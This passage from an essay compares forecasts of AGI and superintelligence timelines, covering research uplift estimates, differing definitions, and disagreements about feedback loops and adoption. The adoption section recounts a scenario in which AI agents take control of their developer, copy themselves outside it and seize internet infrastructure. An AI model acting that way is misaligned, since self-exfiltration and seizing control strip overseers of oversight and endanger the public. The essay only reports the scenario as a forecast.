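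A third possibility is that the model was roughly right and the 1.7 is too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks extra chips for experiments explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. He also cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates that these answers imply a labour uplift of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

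Tadepalli accepts that this probably underestimates AI's total effect, because the survey compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, and because OpenAI may benefit less than Anthropic. But the sevenfold uplift he had earlier used to explain METR's findings would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which he finds hard to believe.

The likely gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on which explanation is right. If better research taste caused the acceleration, AI can speed up its own improvement more than the December model allowed. If extra chips caused much of it, the November forecasts are probably too fast.

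### Forecasters use "superintelligence" for different things

Other forecasters also published short timelines in November 2026, but their dates are for different events. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he thought it was most of a decade away. He describes superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project would call Top-Expert-Dominating AI instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "superintelligence" even for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

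Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in June 2027, Top-Expert-Dominating AI in January 2028, and AI far beyond the best humans in December 2028. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2027 as Mowshowitz uses the term, at the start of 2028 as Patel uses it, and at the end of 2028 as the AI Futures Project uses it. Patel's forecast is therefore good evidence that he expects a short gap between automated research and AGI, but it doesn't show how long he thinks it would take to go from AGI to AI far better than any human.

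Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He defines this milestone by power, so an AI might reach it without being better than people at every task. He also stresses that the timing is highly uncertain (Häggström, 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*).

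Forecasters who define terms differently may agree more, or less, than their dates suggest. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, much later than the November forecasts, but his definition sets a higher bar than automating AI research. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He also made the forecast before METR's report. His 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away, so he considers an early date quite possible. A range that wide for one date is compatible with almost any gap between the milestones, including one of a few months.

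### Disagreement about the feedback loop

Forecasters still disagree after allowing for differences in definitions, and much of the disagreement is about how strongly AI speeds up its own development. In November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated this with Kokotajlo, focusing mainly on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks a much slower path is most likely.

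A forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI combines two judgements, which people can dispute separately:

chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a date = chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then × chance that the rest follows in time

Multiplying invented figures of 80% and 60% gives 48%, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Multiplying 45% and 20% gives 9%. Mowshowitz disagrees with the group only about the first judgement, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He too expects AI that is far more general to follow quickly once one exists.

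Tadepalli also questions the second judgement. METR's report covers only AI research, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who thinks general ability will have to wait for data from other fields. This is a strong objection to any forecast that treats the last step as one more doubling. It doesn't show that the step will be slow, and Tadepalli says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a side.

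He also argues from competition between companies. Google's models caught up with the leaders in 2026, even though Google's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI's help were already decisive, the company that benefited most should be increasing its lead. This is some evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive, but Anthropic may still be ahead with models it hasn't released.

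The task lengths behind some forecasts may also be too long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmarks with task lengths OpenAI and Google measured in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 20 months. The delay would be longer if Naam is right that the lengths measured in real work are also growing more slowly. His criticism weakens *AI 2027* and the earlier versions of the model more than it weakens the November forecasts, which rest mainly on METR's estimate of acceleration.

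Past accuracy gives the faster forecasters some support. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too fast, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18. But these forecasts were about how quickly AI would improve, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The November forecasts also aren't independent of one another, because the AI Futures Project and Patel both relied on METR's report.

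### Disagreement about adoption

Most of these forecasts cover only what AI will be able to do. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Two people could accept that estimate and still disagree by decades about when the economic effects will arrive.

Christiano's scenario has hardly any adoption delay. In Häggström's account of it, AI agents take control of the company that built them, copy themselves outside it and seize the infrastructure that runs on the internet. Nobody has to buy the AI or reorganise a firm around it, so superintelligence and transformative AI arrive almost together.

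One rough way to date a peaceful transformation is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that the leading companies' combined revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is comparable to the output of the whole world economy. The group gives this method some weight but acknowledges that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrived at the end of 2027, the economic transformation would follow about four years later on this trend. If customers took as long to reorganise around AI as factory owners did around electricity, the gap would be several decades.
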